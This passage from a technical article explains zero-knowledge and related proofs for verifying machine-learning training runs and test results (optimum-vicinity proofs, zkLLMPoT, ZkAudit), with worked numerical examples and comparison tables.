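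*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It treats a learning algorithm as a series of questions about the population, such as "What is the average gradient at these weights?" Each question depends on the earlier answers, and asking many such questions of the same records leads to overfitting. To avoid this for $k$ questions, the best methods need a number of records that grows with $\sqrt k$. In Ngo and Kim's design, the operator publishes its answers, so a customer can work out all the questions first, then check the answers together using a number of records that grows only with $\log k$.

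Each customer uses its own records, so a clinic with different patients can check whether the model suits those patients. But the customer has to go through the whole algorithm to work out the questions, so the method saves data but not computing. The hospital has plenty of records and few computers, so it would gain little.

If two operators offer competing models, the customer can also use each operator to check the other. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), both operators report the correct answers and the two models' predictions for a sample of cases. If the reports differ, the customer checks one disputed item itself and then relies on the operator that was right. A single check is enough, which matters when finding one correct answer takes a laboratory experiment. The method needs one honest operator, and it identifies only the better of the two models, which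 may still be bad.

### One gradient instead of every step

For some simple models, the prover can show that the weights are close to the best possible ones for a given dataset, instead of proving that the training run was executed correctly. Tan, Gascón and colleagues take this approach in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. They call a model $w$ *$\varepsilon$-vicinal* if its distance from $w^*$, the set of weights with the lowest loss, is at most $\varepsilon$.

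The verifier doesn't need to know $w^*$. At the lowest point of the loss, the gradient is zero. If the loss is *$m$-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least $m$, the gradient must grow as the weights move away from that point. This gives

$$\|w-w^*\|\le\frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{m}.$$

The value of $m$ is usually unknown. But training often adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to keep the weights small, and if the rest of the loss is convex, the penalty guarantees that $m$ is at least $\lambda$, so the verifier can divide by $\lambda$ instead.

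Take the one-weight model with $x=1.5$ and $y=2$, and add a penalty with $\lambda=0.25$:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(1.5w-2)^2+\tfrac18w^2.$$

The slope is $2.5w-3$, so the best weight is 1.2. If the operator delivers 1.19, the slope is −0.025, and dividing its size by 0.25 shows that the weight is within 0.1 of the best one. This bound is ten times the actual distance of 0.01 because the true curvature is 2.5 rather than 0.25, but it can never be smaller than the actual distance. If the operator delivers 10 instead, the slope is 22 and the bound is 88, which exceeds any sensible limit. The check does not depend on how many steps the operator took.

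In the full protocol, the operator commits to the data and the weights and proves one calculation of the gradient over the whole dataset. The proof includes a lower and an upper limit for every value. It always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding can loosen the final bound but never make it false.

This approach also removes the random seed from the statement being proved. Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models with 1,000 different seeds on each of five datasets. Depending on the dataset, at least one seed reversed between 1.5% and 13.5% of the predictions that a reference model had made with some confidence. An operator could choose such a seed and then prove the run honestly. Among 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum, none reversed a confident prediction, though some reversed predictions that were already close to 50%.

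The seed attack may be weaker than these figures suggest, because an operator that trains until the weights settle has little to gain from choosing a seed. In another experiment, the same team trained 1,000 models on one of the datasets for the same number of passes, and all of them ended within 0.00001 of the optimum. Models that close together are very unlikely to disagree on 3.7% of confident predictions, as models trained on that dataset did in the seed experiment, so the two experiments presumably used different training settings.

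Proving closeness to the optimum took 13 minutes for 30,162 records with 44 features, and 4.9 hours for 246,013 records with 121 features. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' system would take about 30 times as long to prove 1,000 passes over a dataset like the larger one. Measured in logic gates, Tan and colleagues' proof is 246 times smaller than a proof of all 1,000 passes. That is about the size of a proof of four passes, so it would save nothing for the hospital, which ordered only three.

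### Why this fails for deep networks

The loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$ from the discussion of rounding has slope $w^3-w$, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. A verifier given only a proof that the slope is zero can't tell which of these weights the operator delivered. It could even be 0, where the loss has a peak between its minima at −1 and 1.

Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ doesn't solve the problem. The slope becomes $w^3-(1-\lambda)w$, and removing the extra zeros requires $\lambda\ge1$. But then the only minimum is at $w=0$, so whatever the model learned is lost. Tan and colleagues mention special formulations that make some neural networks convex, but they say their technique can't be applied to networks like those whose training Kaizen proves.

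The method also conflicts with the hospital's privacy noise, which moves the weights away from the optimum. A limit on that distance loose enough to accept an honestly trained private model would also give a dishonest operator room to choose the weights. The operator would have to prove that the weights were close to the optimum before the noise was added, and then prove separately that the noise was added correctly.

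### Committing to the model before seeing the test

For large language models, Liang and colleagues drop both the training run and the optimum. In zkLLMPoT, the operator proves only how well a finished model performs on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and a range of acceptable results. The operator prepares the equations for the model and that measure.
2. The operator commits to the weights.
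3. The auditor chooses test texts and sends them to the operator.
4. The operator runs the model on these texts and proves the result, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for functions such as softmax.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the result is in the agreed range.

An operator that knew the texts in advance could train the model on them. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier audit systems and found that most either didn't specify when the auditor reveals the test data or assumed an honest prover. They also note that a secure proof covers only the chosen test data, not the wider population. If a model fails, the auditor needs new texts for the next attempt, because the operator has seen the old ones.

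The usual measure is the loss on the next token. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are $-\ln0.5=0.69$ and $-\ln0.25=1.39$. Liang and colleagues cite an example in which further training on biomedical texts reduced the average loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.4 times as much probability. An auditor who tested only biomedical texts would miss that the same training raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

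Proving the result for one 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs were 17 to 20 MiB, and the one-time commitment to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds.

These times cover only the main operations of a transformer. Liang and colleagues measured each operation separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, so they didn't time a complete proof for a real model. The times are also for only one short text, which is a small test. If every text took as long as the first, testing the largest model on 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

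Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's 15 minutes for a single training step, but the two systems prove different things. An operator that downloaded someone else's model and did no training could pass a zkLLMPoT audit. The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the training algorithm. In their ethics statement, they also warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

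### Asking new questions after training

In ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the operator first proves that the training run was executed correctly. An outsider can then ask about the data and the model by proposing any function $F(\text{data},\text{weights})$. The operator computes the answer and proves that it used the same data and weights as the run.

The estimated cost depends mainly on whether a question requires more training:

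| Question | Test case | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank an item lower than it should? | Film recommendations, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same question | To within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Did the training set contain images similar to a copyrighted one? | 1,020 flower images | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Film recommendations, trained twice | $8,456 |

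The copyright check compares features that a program extracts from each image. It can therefore find altered copies, unlike the hash comparisons described earlier.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answers, but the answers can reveal secrets. If an auditor learns the average income of a lender's 1,000 customers and then of 999 of them, it can calculate the income of the customer left out. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect operators to refuse questions that would reveal the training data. Their system also makes the model's architecture public and doesn't protect against poisoned data.

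### Choosing between the two kinds of proof

A proof about the finished model and a proof of the run leave different questions open:

| What the customer wants to know | Proof of a good test result | Proof of a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work well on new records? | Yes, if the test resembles them | No |
| Did the operator use the agreed data? | No | Yes |
| Did it add the privacy noise? | No | Yes, if the program includes it |
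| Did it do the training the customer paid for? | No | Yes |
| Is the model free of backdoors? | No | Only if the data, base model, program and seed are clean |

The one-weight model from the beginning shows how a correct run can produce a bad result. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weight moves from 1 towards the best value, 3. With a rate of 0.3, it goes from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, moving further from 3 at every step. If the contract specified 0.3, the operator could still produce a valid proof of this run.

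A good test result can't show how the operator obtained the weights, but for some purposes this doesn't matter. If a customer agrees to pay for a certain error rate instead of a number of steps, an operator that reaches it in one pass over the data instead of three hasn't cheated anyone. The customer also doesn't have to guess how many steps the model needs.

Privacy, by contrast, depends on the training procedure. A program that adds noise and one that doesn't can produce exactly the same weights, so no test of the weights alone can prove that the operator added noise. Attacks on the finished model can't prove it either. Shamsabadi and colleagues add that such attacks need a lot of computation and work better if the operator shares intermediate updates and some of its data.

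Tests of whether a model was trained on particular data are also inconclusive. A very low loss on a copyrighted text suggests that the training data included it, but the text may be easy to predict, or the training data may have included only quotations from it.

The hospital receives the weights, so it can test the model on its own records and doesn't need a proof of the score. It still needs evidence that the operator added the privacy noise. The lender keeps its weights secret, so a regulator would need a proof even of the test score. Such a proof takes far less computing than a proof of the run, and both can refer to the same commitment $c_T$. A regulator that already requires a proof of the run could therefore add a test of the model with little extra computing.
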